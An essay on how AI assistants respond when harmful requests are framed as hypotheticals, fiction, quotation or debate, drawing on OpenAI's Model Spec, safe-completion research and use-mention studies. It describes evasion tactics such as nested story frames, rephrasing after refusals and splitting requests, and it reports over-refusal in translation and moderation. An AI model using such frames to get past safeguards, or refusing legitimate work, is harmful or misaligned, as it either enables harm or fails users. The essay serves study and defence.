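# How an AI assistant should respond when users move a request to a hypothetical, abstract or meta level

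## What changes when a request moves up a level

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to decline some requests, including requests for help with fraud or weapons. People often raise these subjects indirectly. A novelist wants a scene with a con artist, a teacher asks how newspapers write about a kind of crime, or a user whose request the assistant has just declined wants to argue about whether the rule makes sense. Most of these people mean what they say, but some choose the novel or the argument because they hope to get something the assistant would refuse if they asked plainly. Both groups may type the same words, and developers and researchers disagree about how the assistant should respond.

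The *object level* of a conversation is its subject, such as how someone carries out a fraud. The *meta level* is talk about the discussion itself, such as how people discuss the fraud, what an answer about it would contain, or which rules should govern that answer. A *frame* is the setting a user puts around a request, such as a hypothetical, a story, a research purpose or a debate. A *pretext* is a frame the user offers insincerely to obtain content the assistant would otherwise withhold. *Operational detail* means the steps, quantities, wording or troubleshooting that would help someone carry out a harmful act.

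Philosophers draw a related line between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that phishing costs banks money uses the word "phishing", while someone who writes that "phishing" has eight letters only mentions it. Quotation is also a kind of mention, so a reporter who prints a racist slogan to condemn it has not endorsed it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models often confuse the two, and traces the discussion to the logicians Alfred Tarski (1931) and W. V. O. Quine (1940). Tarski had a technical reason to care about the distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Tarski's Truth Definitions*. A language with enough resources to talk about its own semantics runs into the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), so logicians keep the language under study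 separate from the metalanguage in which they describe it.

Ordinary English has no such strict separation between levels. The same sentence can belong to either level, and quoting a sentence reproduces it in full, so anyone can take it out of the quotation marks and use it.

### One subject in five forms

Phishing is a convenient test case. A phishing email impersonates a trusted sender, such as a bank or employer, to get the reader to hand over a password or money. An assistant can write the email itself, so the user has very little left to do to cause harm. Phishing is also *dual-use*, meaning that an answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, companies send imitation phishing emails to train their own staff.

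If a user directly asks for an email that would persuade a bank's customers to enter their passwords on a fake page, only a finished email convincing enough to send would satisfy them.

Now the user makes the request hypothetical by asking what a criminal's email would say, or asks for the email as part of a short story. If the user wants the complete text, a satisfying answer still has to include it. The wording may be conditional, or a character may have a name and a motive, but the email is the same as before, and anyone can copy it out without the story.

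A hypothetical inside a hypothetical works the same way. Suppose the story is about a novelist whose character writes the phishing email. The extra layer changes who is responsible for the email within the fiction, but it doesn't change the text of the email, and neither would a third or fourth layer.

Things are different if the user asks how people discuss phishing. A good answer might cover the warning signs that banks publicise, the way news reports treat victims, and the argument among employers over whether imitation emails teach staff anything or merely annoy them. It might quote a phrase or two. A complete working email would be surplus, and the answer would be no worse for lacking one. (The user may go on to ask for a full specimen of the kind the trainers have in mind, but that is the plain request again.)

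The last case is the debate over whether assistants should write phishing emails at all. Supporters can argue that security teams need realistic tests and that many examples are already online, while opponents can point out how easily a criminal could tailor messages to thousands of victims. An assistant can explain both positions, answer objections and say which considerations seem weightier without writing a phishing email. If a user insists on an example for the debate, that is a second request, which the assistant can consider separately.

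### Frames that change the content and frames that don't

The user is still requesting the same content in the hypothetical and the nested hypothetical, but not in the question about discussion or the debate. The number of layers of abstraction is therefore a poor guide to whether the content has changed. The nested story is further removed from the plain request than the question about news coverage, but a response to it could contain the whole email, while the question can be answered without including any of it.

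Calling a request a "story" doesn't settle how an assistant should respond. The word covers a thriller in which a clerk opens a phishing email, hesitates over the sender's address and clicks anyway. That scene depends more on the hesitation than on the email, so two quoted lines are enough. The word also covers a request with one sentence of plot and a demand for a polished email, ready to send. A useful check is to imagine the answer without the email and ask what the user would lose, which for the thriller writer is very little.

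Fiction and quotation can change what an assistant asserts or endorses. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants invented government statistics for a satirical article. The assistant should supply them, and this is not lying because the user does not expect them to be true. An assistant can also quote a statement without endorsing it, so OpenAI lets the assistant reproduce a line of extremist propaganda if it labels the line clearly and explains the harm in it.

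But a phishing email harms a third person who never sees the frame, whether or not the assistant is sincere or endorses the email. The harm from a drug recipe doesn't depend on sincerity or endorsement either, and OpenAI rules out giving precise quantities, temperatures and durations in any context, including in answer to informational or historical questions. So a frame can remove harm that comes from what a speaker asserts or endorses, but it can do very little about harm that comes from what a reader can do with the content. Some content can cause both kinds of harm. A recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group endorses the group and can also be used to recruit, and OpenAI counts it as a violation for an assistant to disclaim the views and then write the pamphlet anyway.

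### Two errors that pull against each other

An assistant can go wrong here by declining a request it could have answered safely (*over-refusal*) or by supplying content that helps someone do harm (*harmful compliance*). Developers want less of both, but simple rules tend to reduce one while increasing the other.

Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant the same message, asking for a short story that contains a full phishing email, and that 990 of them are writers and 10 are thieves. The assistant has only the message to go on, so it can't tell them apart. It can refuse and fail the 990 writers, or comply and give the 10 thieves a phishing email. Different proportions or a more dangerous subject might change which choice is better, but no rule for refusing or complying based on the message alone can avoid both errors.

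The proportion of thieves among people who ask for phishing stories won't stay fixed either. Once a rule allows stories, a thief only has to add a sentence asking for one, so more thieves will. A developer might respond by having the assistant refuse whenever phishing comes up in a story, which stops these thieves but also every crime writer who wants to include phishing. If the developer blocks the topic altogether, the assistant also turns away teachers who ask about phishing and worried customers who paste in a suspicious email to find out whether it is real.

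An assistant can ease the trade-off in two ways. It can get more information about the sender from the rest of the conversation or from the setting in which it is running. It can also give partial help instead of choosing between full help and refusal. For example, it could write the thriller scene with the clerk's hesitation and a couple of lines from the email, which would serve most of the 990 and leave the 10 with little they could send. This is a *safe completion*, an answer that helps as far as possible while leaving out operational detail, and developers now train models to produce such answers. The drawback is that the occasional writer who needs the whole email doesn't get it.

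### What the Model Spec is, and how rules reach a model

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target for behaviour, which the company concedes its models do not yet fully meet. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 and revises it often; its *Model Release Notes* record an update on August 18, 2026. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of developers who build products on the models, then those of users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Most limits on dangerous content are root rules. Much of the rest, including tone and format, consists of defaults that users can change.

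Written rules affect a model only once developers turn them into training. Developers assemble prompts, a *grader* (a person or another model that scores answers) marks the model's responses against the policy, and training makes the high-scoring kind of response more likely. OpenAI gives several reasons why the trained model may still not behave as intended. Training may lag behind changes to the rules, and it cannot cover every situation that real users create. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave badly in new situations. Frames can easily expose this last problem. A model that has learned to refuse requests worded like the plain one may write the email when a story surrounds it, while one that has learned to treat the word "phishing" as a danger sign may refuse the teacher. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released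 a set of tests of how well models follow the Model Spec.

Even as written, the October 2025 version treats some frames differently from others. OpenAI tells the assistant to treat disguised disallowed content, such as text written backwards, in cipher or in another language, as if it were undisguised. The examples don't include fiction, though the same reasoning seems to apply whenever a story contains the whole text. In other cases, the frame changes how the assistant should respond. It should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, although OpenAI admits that a thief could misuse that answer. The compliant answer to the shopkeeper lists methods without detailed instructions for carrying them out, so the frame changes only some of the content.

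A user's stated purpose can change how an AI assistant should respond, even when the request is otherwise the same. The assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but refuse if the person says they are building one, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

Phishing is hard to place in this scheme. The root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour covers a user who announces a plan to defraud people. But OpenAI handles much of the spam and scam problem through its usage policies and enforcement outside the model, reasoning that the violation lies in how people use a text after the assistant has written it. That reasoning is fair, because a good phishing email looks like an ordinary message from a bank. As a result, a reader cannot work out from the Model Spec alone exactly what an assistant should do with each of the five forms.

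People who have thought about such cases tend towards one of three views. The first is that the assistant should judge what its answer would contain and give the framing little or no weight. The second is that it should read the request charitably, because discussion, quotation and fiction are usually what they appear to be, and an assistant that treats them as the act itself wrongs many people. The third is that it should work out the user's purpose as well as the conversation allows, since the same facts can protect a shopkeeper or help a thief. People also disagree about whether, when a user debates the assistant's own rules, a good argument should ever change what the assistant does in that conversation.

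## The case for judging the answer and not the frame

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a question put to OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it replies. Both versions sought the same figures for igniting a small amount of firework material electrically from a distance, and neither mentioned hurting anyone. When the question read like an exercise for an engineering student, o3 worked through it and gave figures and a list of components. When it sounded more like a request for instructions, o3 declined in a single sentence.

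At least one of those replies was a mistake. If the figures are safe to give out, o3 had no reason to withhold them, and if they are dangerous, it should not have given them to the apparent student. Yuan and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, blame the company's training of o3. The model had learned to decide whether a request looked malicious and then either comply in full or refuse outright, so a small change in tone could move it from one to the other.

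An assistant can instead judge a request by what a reader could do with the answer. It can inspect its own draft, but it usually knows a user's motives only from what the user chooses to say. Rules that depend on wording also tend to stop the wrong people. Someone who wants the information for a bad reason can rephrase after a refusal until the assistant answers, while a student who doesn't know that the wording matters may give up.

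OpenAI uses a similar argument in the October 2025 Model Spec, in an example about political persuasion. A user describes his age, family and interests, says how he is thinking of voting, and asks the assistant to change his mind. He seems to consent to whatever persuasion follows, but OpenAI still wants the assistant to give general arguments rather than tailored ones. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This is a small loss for a sincere user, who can still read the general case for the other candidate.

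### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required a model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Yuan and colleagues think this suited early models such as GPT-4 in 2023 but is too crude for models that can reason about a policy. The newer test, "meaningful facilitation", is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas all count towards it. If a user asks which tactics car thieves use, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but nothing more specific.

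Training towards this standard has two stages. In the first, called supervised training, the model learns from examples of good answers. Developers take a prompt on a sensitive subject, attach the relevant safety policy, and have a reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

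OpenAI had already used this procedure, which it calls deliberative alignment, for o3. The difference is in the choices on offer. Where o3 learned to comply or refuse, the new model learns to pick one of three response modes:

- *Direct answer*, for a request that poses no material risk.
- *Safe completion*, for restricted subjects where general, non-operational guidance is acceptable.
- *Refusal with redirection*, for requests the model can't safely meet even in part. It declines politely, gives a short reason and suggests something else it could do.

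The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers earn rewards from two graders. One scores how safe the answer is under the policy (*s*) and the other scores how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward *r* is the product of the two scores:

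*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question and the model could reply in three ways. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Flat refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Bounded answer | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The bounded answer scores highest by a wide margin. For a harmless question, a full answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving it a reward of 0.9, higher than any more cautious response. If the subject is so dangerous that even an overview scores only 0.2 for safety, the bounded answer's reward drops to 0.12, and a refusal with useful alternatives might score higher, at 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Any of the three response modes can therefore score highest, and nobody has to decide whether the user is sincere.

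Multiplying the two scores can also reward a small breach of the policy if the breach adds enough helpfulness. Suppose one more detail in the bounded answer raises its helpfulness to 0.7 and lowers its safety to 0.85. The reward rises from 0.57 to about 0.6, even though the answer is now further outside the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly keeping to the policy, but the formula alone does not ensure this. How often small breaches are rewarded depends on how heavily the safety grader penalises them.

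The safety grader also has to be hard to fool. In the example, the fully operational answer would earn the highest reward if the grader scored its safety above about 0.63. Both graders receive the user's prompt and the final answer, so the safety grader's input includes any story or stated research purpose. If that frame makes the grader more lenient, training will make the model more lenient too.

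### What OpenAI found

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from real ChatGPT use. Roughly two-thirds were about illicit activity, and the rest were about hate, sexual content or sensitive information. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe under the relevant policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

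They compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. One had refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, both of which OpenAI had released.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety was slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. A model can gain a lot on malicious prompts without giving harmful help, because a bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and a refusal that offers useful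 alternatives can score 3.

The differences were larger between the two production models. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

OpenAI's own grader and policy produced those results, so a separate check by human reviewers is useful. Three to five outside reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote which answer. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. For GPT-5 Thinking and o3, the figures were 90% and 85% for safety, and 56% and 32% for helpfulness. The reviewers also preferred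 the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, Yuan and colleagues graded how much harm the unsafe answers could do. For o3, 42.7% of the unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm. For GPT-5 Thinking the figure was 14.7%, with 3.7% of its unsafe answers rated high. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they don't show how often either model gave one.

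GPT-5 Thinking's safety gains over o3 may not all come from the training method, because the models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The controlled pair is much better evidence of the method's effect, and its safety gains are smaller. On the biology prompts, for instance, the two controlled models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. The results are good evidence that a developer can get more helpful answers without giving up safety, but weaker evidence that judging answers is what made GPT-5 Thinking so much safer than o3.

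The experiments also leave open whether the original inconsistency has gone away. Yuan and colleagues show that GPT-5 answered the student-like version of the firework question by withholding the figures, pointing to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offering a checklist of questions for suppliers. But they don't show its reply to the other version, and their main tests score prompts one at a time instead of comparing different wordings of the same request. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which uses matched versions of a task, found that minor paraphrases could still flip a model's behaviour and that even abstract answers were sometimes unsafe.

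*DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that handle images as well as text, found that safe completions were rare. The GPT-5 family had the highest average rate, at 7.9%. Within that family, the small GPT-5-Nano reached 12.9% but was the least stable when the testers slightly altered the inputs. The low rates suggest that, outside OpenAI's own test prompts, models in 2025 still mostly complied or refused, though they don't mean that the remaining answers were unsafe.

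### Rules that hold whatever the frame

The October 2025 Model Spec divides disallowed content into three classes and lets context excuse only one of them. *Prohibited* content, which covers only sexual content involving minors, is disallowed whether fictional or real. *Restricted* content includes dangerous instructions and sensitive personal data, and OpenAI says it has no contextual exceptions except for text that users supply. *Sensitive* content, such as erotica and extreme gore, is acceptable in some scientific, historical, news and artistic settings.

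This is roughly the division one would expect if the answer is what matters, since a weapon recipe, unlike a gory scene, gives its reader a new means of hurting people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a hypothetical question about producing more of a dangerous biological agent, and the approved reply is a plain refusal. In its comment, OpenAI attributes the refusal to malicious intent, although the user hasn't stated any, and the rule on restricted content would lead to the same refusal without it.

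The same reasoning applies to the rule that disguised content counts as the content itself, since a reader can decode a cipher about as easily as they can skip the plot of a story.

The exception for user-supplied text also depends on what the answer adds. The assistant may translate, summarise or reformat restricted material that a user has pasted in, because the user already has it and many other tools could do the same job. It may not fill in missing parts or correct dangerous instructions. OpenAI explicitly rules out a "good cause" exception, so a researcher can't get new dangerous material by explaining the research.

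When an assistant takes actions such as sending emails or deleting files, the frame is often a claim that none of it is real. OpenAI tells the assistant to act as though side effects will be real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if it is probably in a simulation or a test.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) announced further principles for users aged 13 to 17. The assistant should avoid immersive romantic roleplay and first-person sexual or violent roleplay with them, even when it isn't graphic. It should also take extra care with subjects such as body image. CDO Magazine reported that these limits apply even when a request has a "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational" framing.

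A fiction exemption would make little sense for roleplay with a teenager, because all roleplay is fiction. The worry is that taking part might harm the teenager, and a reader can't pick out one dangerous paragraph as they could with a recipe. The assistant therefore has to judge the kind of interaction its answer creates, as well as the information in it.

These limits do depend on the user's age, but the user's framing of the request doesn't settle what that age is. OpenAI said it would use an age-prediction model, apply the under-18 protections when in doubt, and let adults verify their age. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that a dedicated teen version began rolling out on August 18, 2026, and cautions that age prediction and automated protections still have limits. OpenAI updated its Model Spec the same day to clarify its principles on how assistants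 should relate to teenagers.

Models may not follow written limits. Knutsson (2025), in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, reports critics' complaint that examples in a policy document don't prove that models behave consistently. Earlier versions of the Model Spec had banned excessive agreeableness, but models still mirrored users in harmful ways.

OpenAI replaced the text containing these rules on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. That sounds close to judging the answer, but OpenAI has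 also added a section on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend, which gives the model more reason to look beyond the answer.

The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's "red lines" haven't changed, and neither has the instruction to treat side effects as real. He also notes a new rule that the model shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't help much with difficult cases.

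### Refusing cyber requests on their technical content

Computer security is a hard test for this view, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two versions of a request to collect stored passwords from a company's cloud account and then erase the activity logs. The versions differed only in their opening lines, but all three models refused one version and complied with the other.

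Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, propose ignoring a request's stated purpose and rating its technical substance on five scales. To develop the scales, they had experts label a range of prompts, looked for pairs that seemed alike but deserved different treatment, and revised the definitions to tell the two apart. The experts rated the password request as follows.

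| Scale | What the experts estimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the response would show | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much it could improve someone's security | Limited |
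| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for it | Low |

An organisation can then base its own policy on these ratings. One strict example allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, which would rule out the password request in both versions. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter account of the framework, says that a policy this strict would probably block many useful defensive requests. More permissive policies can use all five ratings.

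Rating the content is also more precise than banning a topic. Linder and colleagues compare two almost identical requests about making software run automatically, one for Windows computers and one for a type of network device. Established catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the experts rated the network device request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among legitimate users. A policy could reasonably allow the Windows request and refuse the other.

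Linder and colleagues rate a request on the assumption that the model will comply fully, and their example policies then accept or reject it. They mention partial answers as a possible extension. OpenAI's safe-completion training instead grades the answer the model actually gives, so a request that would be dangerous to meet in full can still get a useful reply.

Experts assigned the framework's ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, for example about how much expertise one data-extraction task required, and the framework doesn't yet include a way to automate the ratings. A larger problem is that it rates one prompt at a time, and judging each answer in isolation has the same weakness. Attackers can split a harmful project into small requests that look innocent separately, as they did in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Linder and colleagues therefore call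 rating individual prompts necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to add controls that track requests across prompts.

### What the answer alone leaves out

An assistant can't easily avoid judging the user altogether. One of Irregular's five scales measures how often legitimate users make a request, and Linder and colleagues treat a low rating as a weak sign of malice. This is still an inference about the user's purpose, though it is based on what people generally ask for rather than on what this user says.

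A routine procedure may be useless to a security professional but a real advance for a novice, so whether an answer "materially lowers the barrier" also depends on who is reading. Linder and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between a user's ability and the expertise in the response, but admit that a single prompt often doesn't reveal that ability. Developers who judge only the answer have to assume a typical reader, so they will be too strict with some people and too lenient with others. Linder and colleagues also suggest giving verified professionals wider access. This would take the user into account through an identity check, which is harder to fake than an opening sentence.

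A user's stated aims still matter in safe-completion training, as they did in the Model Spec's example of the spherical bomb. Once a user announces a clear intention to do harm, Yuan and colleagues want the model to refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. The announcement doesn't make the information more dangerous, so the refusal can't come from judging the answer alone.

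A defender of that test can accept the exception and still keep most of the position, because nobody has a reason to lie about a frame that only ever reduces what the assistant provides. Thieves do have an obvious reason to lie when a frame gets them more help. But the exception does little to stop a careful wrongdoer, who can leave the announcement out.

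## The case for charity toward discussion, quotation and fiction

Judging an answer by what a reader could do with it works well for weapon recipes and stolen passwords, but less well for slurs, threats and propaganda, because much of their harm depends on whether anyone means them. A content moderator checking whether a post breaks a rule against racist abuse has to show the assistant the post. A teacher can't explain why a wartime poster worked without describing it, and a novelist needs a villain to say hateful things. Philosophers ask people to imagine a surgeon who kills one healthy patient to give the organs to five others, because they want to know exactly why that would be wrong. In all these requests the frame is part of what the person is asking for, so an assistant that ignores it answers a different question.

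Safety filters can block a large part of a text even when the user only wants it translated. *LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025) describes a historian's use of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the 1724 memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman whom the Austrians held prisoner for 11 years. After two attempts at each sentence, 174 of 755 remained untranslated because Google's safety filters, which score text separately from the model, had blocked them. One blocked sentence described a beating and a visit to a blacksmith's workshop. The filter rated it sexually explicit, apparently because the Ottoman word for a workplace means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the filters off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

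Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, so these numbers are a poor guide to current assistants. But Tekgürler's concern about blocked sentences doesn't depend on the model. Readers tend to notice a bad translation, whereas they may not notice that software has skipped a blocked sentence, which may be the one in which a victim describes the crime.

### The 2024 study of use and mention

Gligorić and colleagues studied *counterspeech*, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false statements. Such replies often repeat the words they oppose. For example, someone who explains that the stereotype of Jewish greed dates from the Middle Ages has to mention the stereotype. The researchers used 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to misinformation, much of it about COVID-19 vaccines.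 On average, the longest run of words a reply shared with the statement it challenged was 3.4 words.

In the first test, three OpenAI models had to decide whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 had the lowest overall error rate, but it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake in only 7% and 8% of cases, but it classified half of the actual misinformation as mere mention.

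In the second test, which was closer to what a social media platform does, models had to classify whether a text was hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech as toxic, and one older fake-news classifier flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation. A platform that deleted whatever these tools flagged would silence many of the people answering hate speech and misinformation.

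GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread as use in the first test, but only 4.5% of those it had read correctly. This fits the explanation that confusing use with mention causes the wrongful flags, although some texts may simply be hard to classify in both tests.

Other patterns suggest that the models were reacting to particular words. GPT-4 flagged 12% of replies to hate against Jewish people but less than 1% of replies to hate against migrants. Among replies to misinformation, "please" was more common in those it wrongly flagged and "lying" in those it passed, so a polite correction could be flagged when an angry one was not. GPT-4 also flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks (25%, compared with 9.8% of those without). Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, because people tend to quote word for word when the language is especially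 severe.

They then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction with a new prompt, without retraining it. In the prompt, they defined use and mention, explained that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Replies wrongly flagged, before | Replies wrongly flagged, after | Harmful statements caught, before | Harmful statements caught, after |
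|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 8.9% | 1.6% | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 89.6% |

Examples alone reduced wrongful flags to about 5% in both tests, so the full prompt did better than any one part of it. Whether the full prompt reduces errors overall depends on how common each kind of text is. For hate speech, it prevented wrongful flags on about 7 in every 100 replies but missed about 2 more in every 100 hateful statements. On a platform with more than three hateful posts for every reply, it would add more errors than it removed. A platform might still accept that if it considered deleting a reply worse than missing a hateful post.

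### What later work has found

Newer models do better overall, but some still penalise quotation. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases. All four scored above 95% when averaged across hateful and harmless texts, but one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quoted hate speech to oppose it. In its written explanations, the model recognised the quotation but still counted the derogatory words against the text. Defining mention for such a model may not help much, because it already seems to recognise mentions but gives them too little weight.

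A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing abuse. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One sentence in each pair uses a slur as abuse, and the other condemns the same slur. Their best simple classifier labelled 93% of the sentences correctly but got both sentences right in only 82% of the pairs. It passed every condemnation but missed some of the abuse. A leading language model scored 100%, but it had helped write the test, so Yadav and Bhardwaj call the score an optimistic ceiling. Some of their labels are also debatable. They count a sentence as abuse even if it only reports that someone called a woman a slur, which a philosopher would call a mention.

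*Reclaimed* slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still. The speaker is using the word, not quoting it, and its meaning depends partly on who the speaker is. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight AI systems 300 social media posts that members of the relevant communities had labelled. The systems' agreement with the majority label ranged from slightly worse than chance to modestly better. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the results of four systems and worsened those of two. One of the four improved only because it became more lenient towards every post. The definitions changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions.

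Chance and Chang tested older models such as GPT-4o, so the scores may be out of date. Still, definitions plausibly helped more in the 2024 study because a reply to hate speech usually contains the evidence that it is a reply. A post with a reclaimed slur may contain nothing about who wrote it, and a definition can't supply that information.

These experiments all asked models to classify text, but the same confusion can occur when an assistant writes. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), a paper on using models to answer hateful posts, lists typical refusals. In one, the model acknowledges that the user wants to respond to a hateful comment, then declines because the response might contain offensive language.

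### The Model Spec's charitable rules

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the assistant to assume best intentions. If a request is ambiguous and at least one reasonable reading is acceptable, the assistant should choose that reading and not judge the user. For example, someone who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders can lawfully trade their own firm's shares. The assistant also shouldn't ask what users intend in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI doesn't explain this rule, but asking would tend to insult honest users, and dishonest ones could lie.

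OpenAI's main reason for charity is intellectual freedom. It calls the freedom to hear and discuss ideas a foundation of a self-governing society. It worries that an assistant could shut some viewpoints out of public life by repeatedly avoiding a topic, since hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's systems. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to users' freedom to "explore, debate, and create" without arbitrary restrictions.

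The shoplifting example, in which the assistant helps a shopkeeper but not a thief, applies this to a dual-use subject. OpenAI calls the risk of misuse "not ideal", but argues that withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical. If a thief misuses the answer given to the shopkeeper, OpenAI regards that as human misuse rather than AI misbehaviour.

OpenAI requires more of a quotation than the philosophers' distinction between use and mention does. In its example, a user asks to see propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and to know why it is harmful. The approved answer labels the line as propaganda and explains the harm. The rejected answer also puts the line in quotation marks and dates it to the 1930s, but adds only that the slogan was common. Both answers mention the slogan without using it. The rejected answer is clearly worse here because it ignores half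 the question, but for a historian who asks for twenty slogans, one sentence of context for the whole list would be enough.

OpenAI also applies something like the use–mention distinction to commands. Text in quotation marks, attached files and web pages has no authority by default, so the assistant should treat any instructions there as information. Suppose a company uses the assistant to filter spam, and a comment advertising a cryptocurrency ends with a message to AI models that it isn't spam. The assistant should still classify it as spam. An assistant that confuses mention with use can therefore be too obedient as well as too cautious.

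### Text that the user already has

OpenAI lets the assistant transform restricted text that a user has supplied, reasoning that this adds little risk because the user already has it. The assistant may also classify such text or correct its grammar, and OpenAI cites legitimate uses such as content moderation.

The same argument sets the limits. An assistant that fills in missing steps, or fetches the text from a link or a title, gives the user something new. The permission also covers only information, so users can't get the assistant to carry out a forbidden action by calling it a translation.

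Most of Osman Agha's memoir would be easy to translate under this rule. One passage describes a fifteen-year-old girl in sexual terms, and Gemini wouldn't translate it even with the adjustable filters off. OpenAI's rule would also forbid translating it, since it allows no transformation of such content, however old the text. But Gemini also failed to translate a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old girl says only that someone sexually assaulted her. OpenAI explicitly allows non-graphic personal accounts of abuse, and a lawyer might badly need a witness statement of this kind translated.

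The claim that transformation adds little risk is weaker than it looks, because people can have a text without being able to use it. Someone with dangerous instructions in a language they can't read gains a great deal from a translation. A translated recruitment pamphlet can reach readers in a new country, and correcting the grammar of a phishing email removes one of the signs that warn its readers. OpenAI's other reason, that ordinary software can do the same work, is more convincing for common languages and simple corrections than for tasks where there is no good alternative to the assistant. For instance, Tekgürler knew of no translation system built for Ottoman Turkish, which is also why historians wanted Gemini's help.

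### How people react to refusals and partial answers

An assistant that wrongly suspects people also annoys them, and Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They recruited 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot exchanges each, and gave them a motive for each neutral-sounding question. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or someone who wanted to use the jokes against a particular group.

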